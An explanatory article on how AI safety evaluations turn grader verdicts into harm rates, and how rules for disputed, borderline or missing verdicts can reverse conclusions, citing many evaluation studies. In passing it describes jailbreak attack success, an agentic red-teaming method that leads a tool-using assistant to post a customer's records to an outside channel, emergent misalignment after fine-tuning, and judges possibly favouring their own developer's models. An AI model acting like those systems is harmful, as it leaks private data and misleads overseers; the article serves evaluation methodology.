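# Judge-error sensitivity analysis: how the treatment of grader disagreements can change the conclusions of safety evaluations

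## How judges' verdicts become a harm rate

Judge-error sensitivity analysis checks the conclusions of AI safety evaluations. A safety evaluation typically measures how often a language model gives harmful responses. Researchers use that rate to conclude, for example, that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. The rate depends on graders, who make mistakes and disagree with one another. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers redo the calculation using other defensible ways of handling those mistakes and disagreements, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

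### What an evaluation counts

A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts, often requests that a model ought to refuse. The system under test responds to each prompt. A judge reads the response, usually together with the prompt, and returns a verdict of harmful or nonharmful. The judge may be a language model with grading instructions, a classifier trained for the task, or a person. The harm rate is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful. When the prompts are adversarial, meaning reworded to get around the model's safety training, researchers call this figure the attack success rate.

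In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from what they call the oracle criterion, a rule that would label any response correctly if anyone could apply it perfectly. Since nobody can, researchers compute the harm rate from the judge's verdicts, although they want to make a claim about the harm rate under the criterion.

Researchers can also use the same name for rates that count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31%. For the first attack, the original researchers had generated 392 responses to every prompt and sent the most promising one to the judge; for the rival, they had generated only one response. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. From here on,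 the harm rate counts individual responses, one per prompt.

### Checking a judge against reference labels

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from human annotators. The comparison fits in a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper largely from Meta, give a real case with 1,000 responses, 83 of them safety violations according to the reference labels. For the judge that they call A, the counts are these:

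| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: nonharmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harmful | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| Judge A: nonharmful | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Harmful is the positive class here and everywhere below. The 133 are therefore false positives, or false alarms, and the 20 are false negatives, harmful responses that the judge missed. Four measures come out of the table:

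- Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful: 63 of 83, or 76%. (It has nothing to do with the "sensitivity" in sensitivity analysis.)
- Specificity is the share of truly nonharmful responses that the judge labels nonharmful: 784 of 917, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of the judge's harmful verdicts that are right: 63 of 196, or 32%.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.61. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0.

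Statistical papers on judges often use "positive" for a correct answer or a passed task, so readers have to translate the terms. If nonharmful were the positive class, sensitivity and specificity would swap places and J would stay the same, but precision would become the share of nonharmful verdicts that are right. For judge A, that share is 784 of 804, or 98%, compared with a precision of 32% when harmful is the positive class.

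"Truly harmful" in these definitions means harmful according to the reference label, and reference labels can be poor. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 42,899 responses that were given the benchmarks' labels for the prompts, without anyone labelling the responses themselves. A polite refusal of a harmful request could therefore be labelled "harmful", and a judge that recognised the refusal would be counted as mistaken.

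Judge A labels 196 of the 1,000 responses harmful, a harm rate of 19.6%, when the reference labels put it at 8.3%. The relation between the two figures is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first term contributes 6.3 percentage points and the second, the false alarms, 13.3. When harm is rare, nearly all responses are nonharmful, and a modest error rate on so many of them outweighs everything the judge gets right about the few harmful ones. (Running the equation backwards gives a corrected rate, which a later section takes up.)

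The same equation can be rearranged as (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, so J determines how much of a true difference between systems a judge shows. If two systems truly differ by 10 points, judge A will show a difference of about 6, provided that its error rates are the same on both. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J for this reason. Their judge B catches only 47 of the 83 violations but raises 69 false alarms, compared with A's 133. B matches the reference labels more often (89.5% against 84.7%), but its J is lower, at 0.49, so it would shrink differences between systems more. The better judge for comparing systems can still be worse for estimating a harm rate. B's rate of 11.6% is much closer than A's to the true 8.3%, because its misses happen to offset some of its false alarms.

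### High agreement with different rates

Many studies have no reference labels, so they report how often two judges agree, but high agreement can hide a large difference between the harm rates the judges produce. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 grade the same 190 responses from attacks on multimodal systems. The scale had five levels, and only the top one, full compliance with the harmful request, counted as a successful attack. The judges agreed on whether a response reached that level in 176 of 190 cases, or 93%. In all 14 disputed cases, GPT-4o chose the top level and GPT-5.2 chose a lower one. The attack success rate was therefore 12.1% under GPT-4o and 4.7% under GPT-5.2. The sample was stratified, so neither figure estimates the rate for the whole benchmark, but the difference between the judges on these responses is real.

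The same arithmetic applies to any two judges. Let *b* be the number of responses that only one judge labels harmful, *c* the number that only the other does, and *n* the total. The share of disputed responses is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, and the gap between the two harm rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The gap can never be larger than the disputed share, and the two are equal when all disputes run in one direction, as they did here. Disagreement on 7% of responses can seem negligible when reported as 93% agreement, but it is larger than a harm rate of 5%. If *b* and *c* are equal, two judges can dispute many responses and still report identical rates.

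Percentage agreement can also be high by chance when harm is rare. Two judges who each labelled a random 5% of responses harmful, without reading any of them, would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa (for two judges) and Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (for several) correct for chance agreement. For all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the 190 responses just described, kappa is about 0.53.

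Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, give the clearest example of how far the judges' raw overlap can differ from alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. They gave six language-model judges the same responses from GPT-4o-mini and asked for yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria: safety, helpfulness, refusal, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Of the English prompts, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence and other overt harms. On the safety criterion, the judges' verdicts overlapped 92% of the time for the overt harms, with an alpha of 0.60. For the regulated fields, they overlapped 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

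Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting both figures, since a very uneven split of labels can also lower alpha even when judges mostly agree. But neither figure shows which judge chose "harmful" when the two disagreed, and the harm rate depends on that. To see it, a reader needs four counts: the items labeled harmful by both judges, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

### Mistakes, random variation and different definitions

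Judges disagree for at least three reasons, and what a study can do about a disagreement depends on its cause.

One is a plain mistake, where the definition of harm settles the case and the judge gets it wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a response that assigned a named woman in Nairobi a credit score range of 700 to 750, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English text safe and its Hindi translation unsafe. The two verdicts cannot both be right under one definition, and a human annotator agreed with the unsafe verdict. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, many judges scored close to that, and one fell to 45% on one combination of model and attack. The test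 was hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Accuracy over all responses would presumably be higher. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels, so a study's undisputed verdicts can still be wrong.

A judge can also return a different verdict when it grades the same response again with the same instructions, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts shifted towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. They were concentrated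 in prompts where the judge had no clear preference.

The 21% figure is probably too high for harm labels, because choosing the better of two answers is a finer decision than spotting a harmful one. Grading answers against a rubric has given lower figures, though also outside safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one language-model judge repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items. In the same paper, a judge of another type, asked for yes-or-no verdicts, changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3% of the items in one data set, always where its estimated probability was close to one half. In a check reported in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a multimodal safety benchmark, the judge scored identical outputs three times and the average scores hardly moved. This result is reassuring about averages but is weaker evidence about single verdicts, because Yorke also found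 stable averages.

The remaining source of disagreement is that judges use different definitions of harm. Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges over about 563,000 responses and got a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23. Judges that grade how far a response complies with the request diverged systematically from judges that check it against a list of hazard categories. Two of the seven, a compliance rubric called StrongREJECT and a general safety prompt, had a kappa of 0.03 even though both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the underlying model can hardly explain their disagreement. Some of it may come from converting StrongREJECT's continuous score into a yes or no, but most of it seems to come from differences in what the two sets of instructions measure.

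Human labellers follow definitions too. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to grade the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. The *MUSE* scale reserves its top level for responses that transfer a harmful capability. A labeller could therefore correctly label the same broken code harmful under one scheme and not under the other. Even with a single scheme, two people in Wang and colleagues' validation reached a kappa of only 0.56 on whether a response was full compliance.

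In practice, the sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the six judges in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, labelled most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. It matched the other judges on only 45% of these verdicts. Haiku may have been making errors, but the study's instructions listed advice in regulated domains, where bad guidance can do damage, among the examples of unsafe content. On one reading, Haiku was the judge that followed them. The study has no reference labels to settle this, and human labels would not have helped until someone had decided how to read that instruction.

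Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, shows the same difficulty with the judge model and the written definition of harm both held fixed. Twelve differently worded grading prompts gave harm rates for DeepSeek V3 that ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The definition didn't settle whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the wording of each prompt influenced the judge's answer. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified.

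Mistakes and random variation are errors against a single truth, so a study can estimate how frequent they are and allow for them. A difference in how harm is defined counts as an error only once the study has stated which definition it means. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning before then. The study therefore has to state its definition before it estimates an error rate, because a rate estimated against the wrong definition would move the harm rate towards the value that a different definition would give.

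### An invented example

Such disputes matter most when a study compares two conditions. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports only moderate positive correlations between its judges' verdicts. It gives results under several judges because an improvement under one may not hold under another.

The following example, which later sections also use, is invented, with numbers chosen to make the problem easy to see. In a study of a defence, two judges grade 500 responses from a system without the defence and 500 from the same system with it. The researchers want to claim that the defence reduces harm.

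| Invented data | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges: harmful | 100 | 60 |
| Only judge 1: harmful | 30 | 100 |
| Only judge 2: harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Neither judge: harmful | 350 | 320 |
| Total responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harm rate, judge 1 | 26% | 32% |
| Harm rate, judge 2 | 24% | 16% |

When the defence is switched on, the harm rate rises from 26% to 32% based on judge 1's verdicts but falls from 24% to 16% based on judge 2's.

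## Counting disputed responses as harmful, as nonharmful, or not at all

Researchers with two judges can treat disputed responses in four simple ways. They can count them all as nonharmful, count them all as harmful, leave them out, or have people decide each one. Let *a* be the share of responses that both judges label harmful, *s* the share that they dispute, and *w* the fraction of the disputed responses that the researchers count as harmful. Then

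harm rate = *a* + *ws*.

Counting disputed responses as nonharmful sets *w* to 0, so a response counts as harmful only if both judges label it harmful. This rule is often called AND or intersection in papers. Under the OR or union rule, disputed responses count as harmful, so *w* is 1 and one judge's harmful label is enough. When people review the disputes, *w* is the fraction they label harmful, a case covered in a later section. The formula treats every undisputed verdict as correct. Bounds that allow for errors shared by both judges come later.

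### When the sign flips

If two systems have the same *w*, the difference between their harm rates is

difference = Δ*a* + *w*Δ*s*,

where Δ*a* is the difference between their shares of undisputed harmful responses and Δ*s* the difference between their disputed shares. As *w* goes from 0 to 1, the difference moves in a straight line from Δ*a* to Δ*a* + Δ*s*. It crosses zero on the way only if Δ*s* has the opposite sign to Δ*a* and is larger in size. The crossing, or tipping point, is at *w* = −Δ*a*/Δ*s*. So a conclusion is at risk when the system with fewer undisputed harmful responses also has more disputed ones, and the second gap is bigger than the first.

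The invented study of a defence has this pattern. The judges agree that 20% of the undefended responses are harmful and disagree about another 10%. For the defended responses, the figures are 12% and 24%.

| Invented data | Undefended | Defended | Defended minus undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed counted as nonharmful | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Disputed counted as harmful | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
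| Disputed left out | 22.2% | 15.8% | −6.4 points |

Here Δ*a* is −8 points and Δ*s* is +14 points, so the tipping point is 8/14, or about 0.57. The defence reduces harm if fewer than 57% of the disputed responses are truly harmful, and increases it if more are. At the tipping point, both conditions have a harm rate of 25.7%.

Checking a result over the whole range of *w* requires calculating the difference only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. Because the line is straight, a difference that has the same sign at both values has that sign at every value in between.

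### A different *w* for each system

That guarantee holds only if *w* is the same for both systems. It may not be, because a defence may change the kind of response that judges dispute as well as the number. In the invented example, counting all the defended system's disputes as nonharmful and all the undefended system's as harmful gives the lowest possible difference, 12% − 30% = −18 points. The opposite choice gives the highest, 36% − 20% = +16 points. The sign is the same for every pair of values only if one system's highest possible rate (*a* + *s*) is below the other's lowest possible rate (*a*), which is a much stricter test than checking the two ends.

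Researchers who rely on one judge choose a separate *w* for each system, usually without noticing. In the invented data, judge 1 labels 100 of the 120 disputed defended responses harmful but only 30 of the 50 disputed undefended ones, so following judge 1 means a *w* of 0.83 for the defended system and 0.60 for the undefended one. Following judge 2 means a *w* of 0.17 for the defended system and 0.40 for the undefended one.

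In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses to prompts built with GCG, an automated attack. Half the responses came from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. Human labels put the success rates at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation model gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation model's gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both judges' errors were mostly on Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 human-labelled successes, mainly fake news and fake reviews, but only 5 of Llama-2's. The moderation model flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes, nearly all of them apparent refusals, and 11 from Llama-2. Because the errors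 differ so much between the two models, using the same *w* for both would be hard to defend.

### Four models under two judges

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang et al., 2026) reports enough figures to test an ordering of models both ways. Its method searches for innocent requests that lead a tool-using assistant to do harm. In one scenario, the assistant finishes a billing task by posting a customer's records to a channel shared with an outside company. The researchers ran 250 scenarios once against each of four models, in a simulated set of 30 online services. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the results. To vote "harmful", a judge had to find a material harm, a plausible cause and a benign request, so the judges could agree about the harm and still vote differently.

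| Model tested | Both judges (*w* = 0) | Either judge (*w* = 1) | Disputed | Claude Opus 5 alone | GPT-5.6 Sol alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% | 29.2% | 52.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% | 15.2% | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 19.6% |

Changing the rule raises GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 19.6% to 50.0% and nearly quadruples Claude Opus 4.8's, but the four models rank in the same order in every column of rates. Because the order is the same at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, it is also the same at any value in between, as long as that value is used for all four models.

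The ranking mostly does not hold if *w* can differ between models. Each model's rate can then lie anywhere between the values in its first two columns, and only one of the six pairs of models has ranges that don't overlap. GLM-5.2, at 31.6% or more, stays above Claude Opus 4.8, at 28.4% or less. The order of the other five pairs could change, but some changes are more plausible than others. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate to exceed GLM-5.2's, at least 89% of DeepSeek's disputed scenarios would have to be harmful and at most 5% of GLM's, which is hard to believe. DeepSeek's rate would exceed GPT-5.6 Sol's if half of DeepSeek's disputed scenarios were harmful and fewer than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's were.

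There is some evidence that *w* differs here. Claude Opus 5 voted "harmful" more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on three of the models, by the widest margin when GPT-5.6 Sol was judging its own responses, but less often on Claude Opus 4.8. This would be consistent with judges being lenient towards models from their own developer, but it isn't proof, because the study has no reference labels to show which judge was right.

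The ordering also has weaknesses besides judge error. With both judges required, GPT-5.6 Sol has 49 scenarios and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 45, a difference that chance could easily produce. The search also adapted to each model, so the four models did not face the same 250 scenarios.

### What leaving responses out assumes

Leaving disputed responses out gives a harm rate of *a*/(1 − *s*), the rate among the undisputed responses. Setting *a* + *ws* equal to this rate and solving gives *w* = *a*/(1 − *s*). Leaving disputed responses out therefore gives the same result as assuming that they are harmful exactly as often as undisputed ones, so it is not a neutral choice. In the invented example, that means a *w* of 0.158 for the defended system and 0.222 for the undefended one.

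Although these values differ between the systems, leaving disputes out cannot reverse a result that holds at both *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. Suppose one system has fewer undisputed harmful responses, and so the lower harm rate at *w* = 0, and more undisputed nonharmful ones, and so the lower harm rate at *w* = 1. Its ratio of harmful to nonharmful responses among the undisputed ones is then also lower, so its harm rate is lower when disputes are left out. When the results at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 conflict, leaving disputes out can favour either system. In the invented example, it favours the defence.

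Leaving out disputed responses assumes that they are harmful about as often as the rest, which is often implausible because judges tend to dispute the responses that are hard to classify. In the data from Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were not successful attacks and that 10 were, and they disputed the other 112. Leaving out those 112 gives a success rate of 10 in 928, or 1.1%, against 4.6% (48 of 1,040) by the human labels. The human labels counted 39 of the disputed responses, or 35%, as successful attacks. The paper's first author supplied all the labels, so 35% is a rough estimate, but the assumption would hold only if the true figure were close to 1%.

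Leaving out disputed responses also changes what the rate describes. It originally covered all of a system's responses to a set of prompts, but now it covers only the responses on which the judges agreed. Adding or replacing a judge would change which responses those are. When researchers compare two systems, the rates also cover different sets of prompts. The invented study keeps 450 of 500 undefended responses but only 380 of 500 defended ones, so the two conditions no longer have the same prompts, even if they began with them. Researchers can fix this by dropping a prompt from both conditions whenever either response to it is disputed. This makes the comparison fair on the remaining prompts, but it discards even more of the prompts whose responses are hard to judge.

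### Which convention is cautious

A convention is cautious if it makes a claim harder to support, so the same convention can be cautious for one claim and generous for another. A developer who claims that a model rarely does harm should count disputed responses as harmful, because this gives the highest rate of harm consistent with the judges' votes. For researchers who claim that an attack works, that choice is generous, and the strict rule is to count a response as harmful only if both judges do. Jung and colleagues present an attack and use the strict rule for their main results. If OpenAI cited the same experiment as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe, the cautious figure would be the 50.0% that includes disputed responses, not the 19.6% from the strict rule.

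Kim, An and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *KSAFE-MM*, a benchmark of Korean prompts that combine text and images. They count a response as harmful if either of two judges does, because the judges missed different harms. GPT-5 nano passed a comment mocking delivery workers' protests because it contained no usable instructions, and Qwen3-235B passed a list of techniques for manipulating public opinion as educational. On the part of the benchmark about Korean culture, the average harm rate over 12 models was 30.9% under this rule and 13.8% when both judges had to agree. On the part about general risks, the figures were 37.9% and 19.2%. The rule suits someone choosing a model who wants to avoid missing harmful behavior, but it also makes it easier to conclude that current models are unsafe.

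Kim and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the rule changes only the level of the rates and not the safety ordering. The most and least vulnerable models are the same under all the rules they tried, but the rank correlation with the main ordering falls as low as 0.69 (Spearman) or 0.52 (Kendall). A Kendall correlation of 0.52 means that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models change places.

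For a claimed improvement, the strict test is to count disputed responses as harmful if the change produces more disputes, and as nonharmful (*w* = 0) if it produces fewer. In the invented example, the defended system has more disputes, so the strict test counts them as harmful. When the claim is that one attack beats another, the strict test also depends on which has more disputes. Jung and colleagues' attack succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.6% of scenarios, and a rival method, STAC, in 6.0%, when both judges had to count it as a success. The judges disagreed on 20.8% of the scenarios from the new attack. If they disagreed on more than 22.4% of STAC's, STAC would come out ahead under the either-judge rule. Jung and colleagues give either-judge rates only for their own method, so requiring both judges, which is a strict test of how well their attack works, may not be a strict test of whether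 it works better than STAC.

The effect can go in either direction within one paper. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes a small addition to a model's weights, meant to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. The paper tests it on publicly available fine-tuned versions of four base models, with three language-model judges. The table shows the average gain in the paper's safety score, in percentage points.

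| Base model | Majority of judges decides | One "safe" vote is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +2.1 |

Counting disputes as safe multiplies the gain for the two small models and shrinks it for the two larger ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of responses that all three judges considered unsafe fell by 26.6 points, but the share that at least two considered unsafe fell by only 8.5. The share with exactly two unsafe votes must therefore have risen by about 18 points, which means the addition mostly turned unanimous unsafe verdicts into split ones.

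Han and Takahashi rejected the looser rule because it inflated the gains on the small models, and they used the majority vote for their main results. That was reasonable, but none of the five rules they compared classifies a response as unsafe on a single unsafe vote, which would have been the natural strict test for the small models. They also found that relying on one judge could erase or reverse the small models' safety gain. Across the whole evaluation, all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the labels, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

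Counting disputed responses as harmful is cautious but not necessarily more accurate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for models that behave badly after narrow fine-tuning, compares ways of combining two judges' verdicts against human labels. Calling a response misaligned only when both judges did matched the human labels slightly better than doing so when either judge did, with an agreement of 0.71 versus 0.66. The order could easily reverse with other judges or another definition of harm.

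### Majorities in larger panels

With three or more judges, researchers have to choose how many votes make a response harmful. The threshold can range from one vote to all of them, with a majority or a supermajority, such as four votes out of five, in between. Raising the threshold never increases the harm rate and can lower it substantially. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), three judges graded 26,697 responses to harmful requests presented as art criticism. All three rated the attack successful in 12.7% of cases, and at least one did in 64.4%. The judges' individual rates were 20.8%, 38.8% and 60.1%. If those rates cover the same responses, a majority rule would give about 43%.

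Under a majority vote, the difference between two systems' harm rates can fall outside the range set by counting all disputed responses as harmful or all as nonharmful. With three judges, a majority rule sets *w* to the fraction of disputed responses that received two harmful votes rather than one, and that fraction can differ between systems. One system can therefore have the lower harm rate both when one harmful vote suffices and when all three are needed, but the higher rate under a majority. Checking the two extremes is enough if *w* is the same for both systems, but with three or more judges, researchers have to check every vote threshold. If one system has the lower rate at each threshold, it also has the lower rate under any scoring scheme in which an additional harmful vote never reduces a response's weight.

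Results under the "any harmful vote" and "unanimous harmful vote" thresholds also depend on the size of the panel. Adding a judge can only increase the number of responses with at least one harmful vote and reduce the number with a unanimous one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) shows the effect on accuracy in another field. It tested committees of two to five judges that accepted a computer query only if all members approved it, which is equivalent to counting a response as harmful if any judge flags it. The larger committees accepted fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. A harm rate described as "flagged by any judge" is therefore hard to compare between a study with two judges and one with five.

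The treatment of disputed responses sometimes makes no difference to a study's conclusions. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), three judges were unanimous on 96.1% of 17,888 responses. Requiring three votes instead of one to count a response as harmful could change the overall harm rate by at most 3.9 points, while the reported differences between conditions are several tens of points. Unless the disputes were heavily concentrated in a few conditions, even using a separate *w* for each condition could not reverse those results.

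Majority voting removes errors that judges make independently of one another, but not errors they share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a panel of 32 models on language-inference questions, which ask how two sentences relate logically. The panel's majority vote was more accurate than the average model on all three data sets but beat the best single model on only one. All 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 50 questions in total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been far below one in each data set. Some of those questions may have been hard or mislabelled, but a supermajority rule would not have helped with any of them.

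When most judges share a bias, majority voting makes it worse. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models reviewed content for safety. When the reviewers saw no messages from their peers, the majority vote produced fewer false alarms than the average reviewer. After all six saw the same message with a wrong label, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%, and the majority vote's reached 100%.

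## Cut-offs, middle categories and missing verdicts

The previous sections treated every verdict as either harmful or nonharmful. But many judges return a score from 0 to 100 or one of several categories, and some responses get no usable verdict. Researchers have to convert these results to two labels before they can compare verdicts.

These choices can reverse a result even when there is only one judge. In the invented study of a defence, judge 2 labelled 120 of 500 undefended responses and 80 of 500 defended ones harmful. Suppose that 10 of the remaining undefended responses and 60 of the remaining defended ones were unclear cases, which might have scored just below the cut-off, complied in part, or come back empty.

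| Invented data, judge 2 | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear counted as nonharmful | 120/500 = 24% | 80/500 = 16% |
| Unclear counted as harmful | 130/500 = 26% | 140/500 = 28% |
| Unclear left out | 120/490 = 24.5% | 80/440 = 18.2% |

Lowering the cut-off, or counting a middle category as harmful, changes only the numerator. Removing responses changes the denominator, and also the numerator if the judge had labelled any of them harmful. If a filter for incoherent text removed 60 defended responses, 20 of which judge 2 had labelled harmful, the defended rate would be 60/440, or 13.6%. Removing responses raises the rate if they were labelled harmful less often than the rest, and lowers it if they were labelled harmful more often.

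The formula *a* + *ws* also works here, where *s* is the share of unclear responses and *w* is the fraction of them counted as harmful. In the invented data, the tipping point is *w* = 0.8, so the defence looks worse only if more than 80% of the unclear responses count as harmful.

### Where the cut-off falls

The best evidence on cut-offs comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers usually have a judge score each response from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. They count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

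Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same responses under different versions of this rule. For a model fine-tuned on a legal data set, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.0% if it did. The judge, GPT-4o mini, must have given exactly 30 to about 15% of the responses, presumably because it tends to give round scores.

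Gupta and colleagues recommend replacing the judge's most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This average rarely lands on exactly 30, and the rate was 32.7% under both versions of the rule. Averaging solves the problem of ties, but responses that score near 30 will still change label if researchers move the cut-off to 25 or 35.

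The same experiments show that the result of a comparison can stay the same even when the rates change. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd data sets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of ordinary answers with a scatological theme. The table shows the misalignment rates and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Judge and rule | Aesthetic | Scatological | Gap |
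|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 30 not counted | 3.7% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 counted | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 not counted | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 counted | 12.9% | 7.2% | 5.7 |

The aesthetic data set has the higher rate in every row, but the largest gap is ten times the smallest. A gap of 0.6 points on roughly a thousand responses per model could easily be due to chance.

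The full distribution of scores determines whether two systems rank the same way at every cut-off. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of a system's responses that score below a cut-off *t*, where low scores are bad. The difference between two systems at that cut-off is the vertical gap between their *F* curves, so the ranking can reverse only if the curves cross. Checking only the highest and lowest cut-offs can miss a reversal, because the curves can cross and then cross back. Researchers can plot both curves from the judge's existing scores, without grading anything again.

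Changes in grading can overturn a claim about the size of an effect more easily than a claim about its direction. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether methods that train a model to agree with itself changed the misalignment rate by more than 5 points. A method in which the model revises its own drafts reduced emergent misalignment by 5.3 points on average. A slightly different cut-off on the judge's scores could bring that average below 5 points. Africa and Mani also report that misalignment fell in about three quarters of the runs with this method. That count is probably less sensitive to the cut-off, although runs with very small changes could still switch direction.

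The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites Gupta and colleagues on this problem and tests its own ranking for it. The two papers share three authors, so they are not independent. The benchmark ranks eight models by how much their misaligned behaviour increases after fine-tuning on 13 data sets. The test recalculated this ranking for 15 pairs of cut-offs, with coherence at 30, 50 or 70 and alignment at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The rank correlation with the standard ranking never fell below 0.976, the value produced by swapping two neighbours in a list of eight.

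All the swaps were among four models in the middle, whose scores ran from 0.197 to 0.236 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The two highest-scoring models, at 0.565 and 0.306, and the two lowest, at 0.079 and 0.001, kept their places. The scores were also fairly steady across the 15 pairs, with a standard deviation between 3% and 12% of the mean for every model except the one near zero.

This is much more stable than Gupta and colleagues' rates, for several likely reasons. The benchmark uses weighted averages, so ties are rare. It measures each model's change from its own starting point, which may cancel part of a cut-off's effect, and it averages over thousands of prompts. The models at the top and bottom are also so far apart that a cut-off would have to change their scores a great deal to reorder them. Between models as close as the middle four, the choice of cut-off can still change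 which ranks higher.

### Evasive answers

Many grading schemes have a category for responses that neither refuse a harmful request nor fulfil it. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) studied how judges use this category. The study took 100 harmful requests, chosen because a model refused them when asked plainly, and applied nine known types of attack to each separately, such as placing the request in a story or in the past tense. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each answered the resulting 900 prompts. Eight language-model judges with the same grading instructions then sorted both sets of responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish.

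The compliance rate counts only the compliance class, so evasive answers count as nonharmful. The non-refusal rate counts everything except refusals, so evasion and gibberish count as successes for the attacker.

| Judge | Compliance: Qwen set | Compliance: Gemma set | Non-refusal: Qwen set | Non-refusal: Gemma set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
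| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

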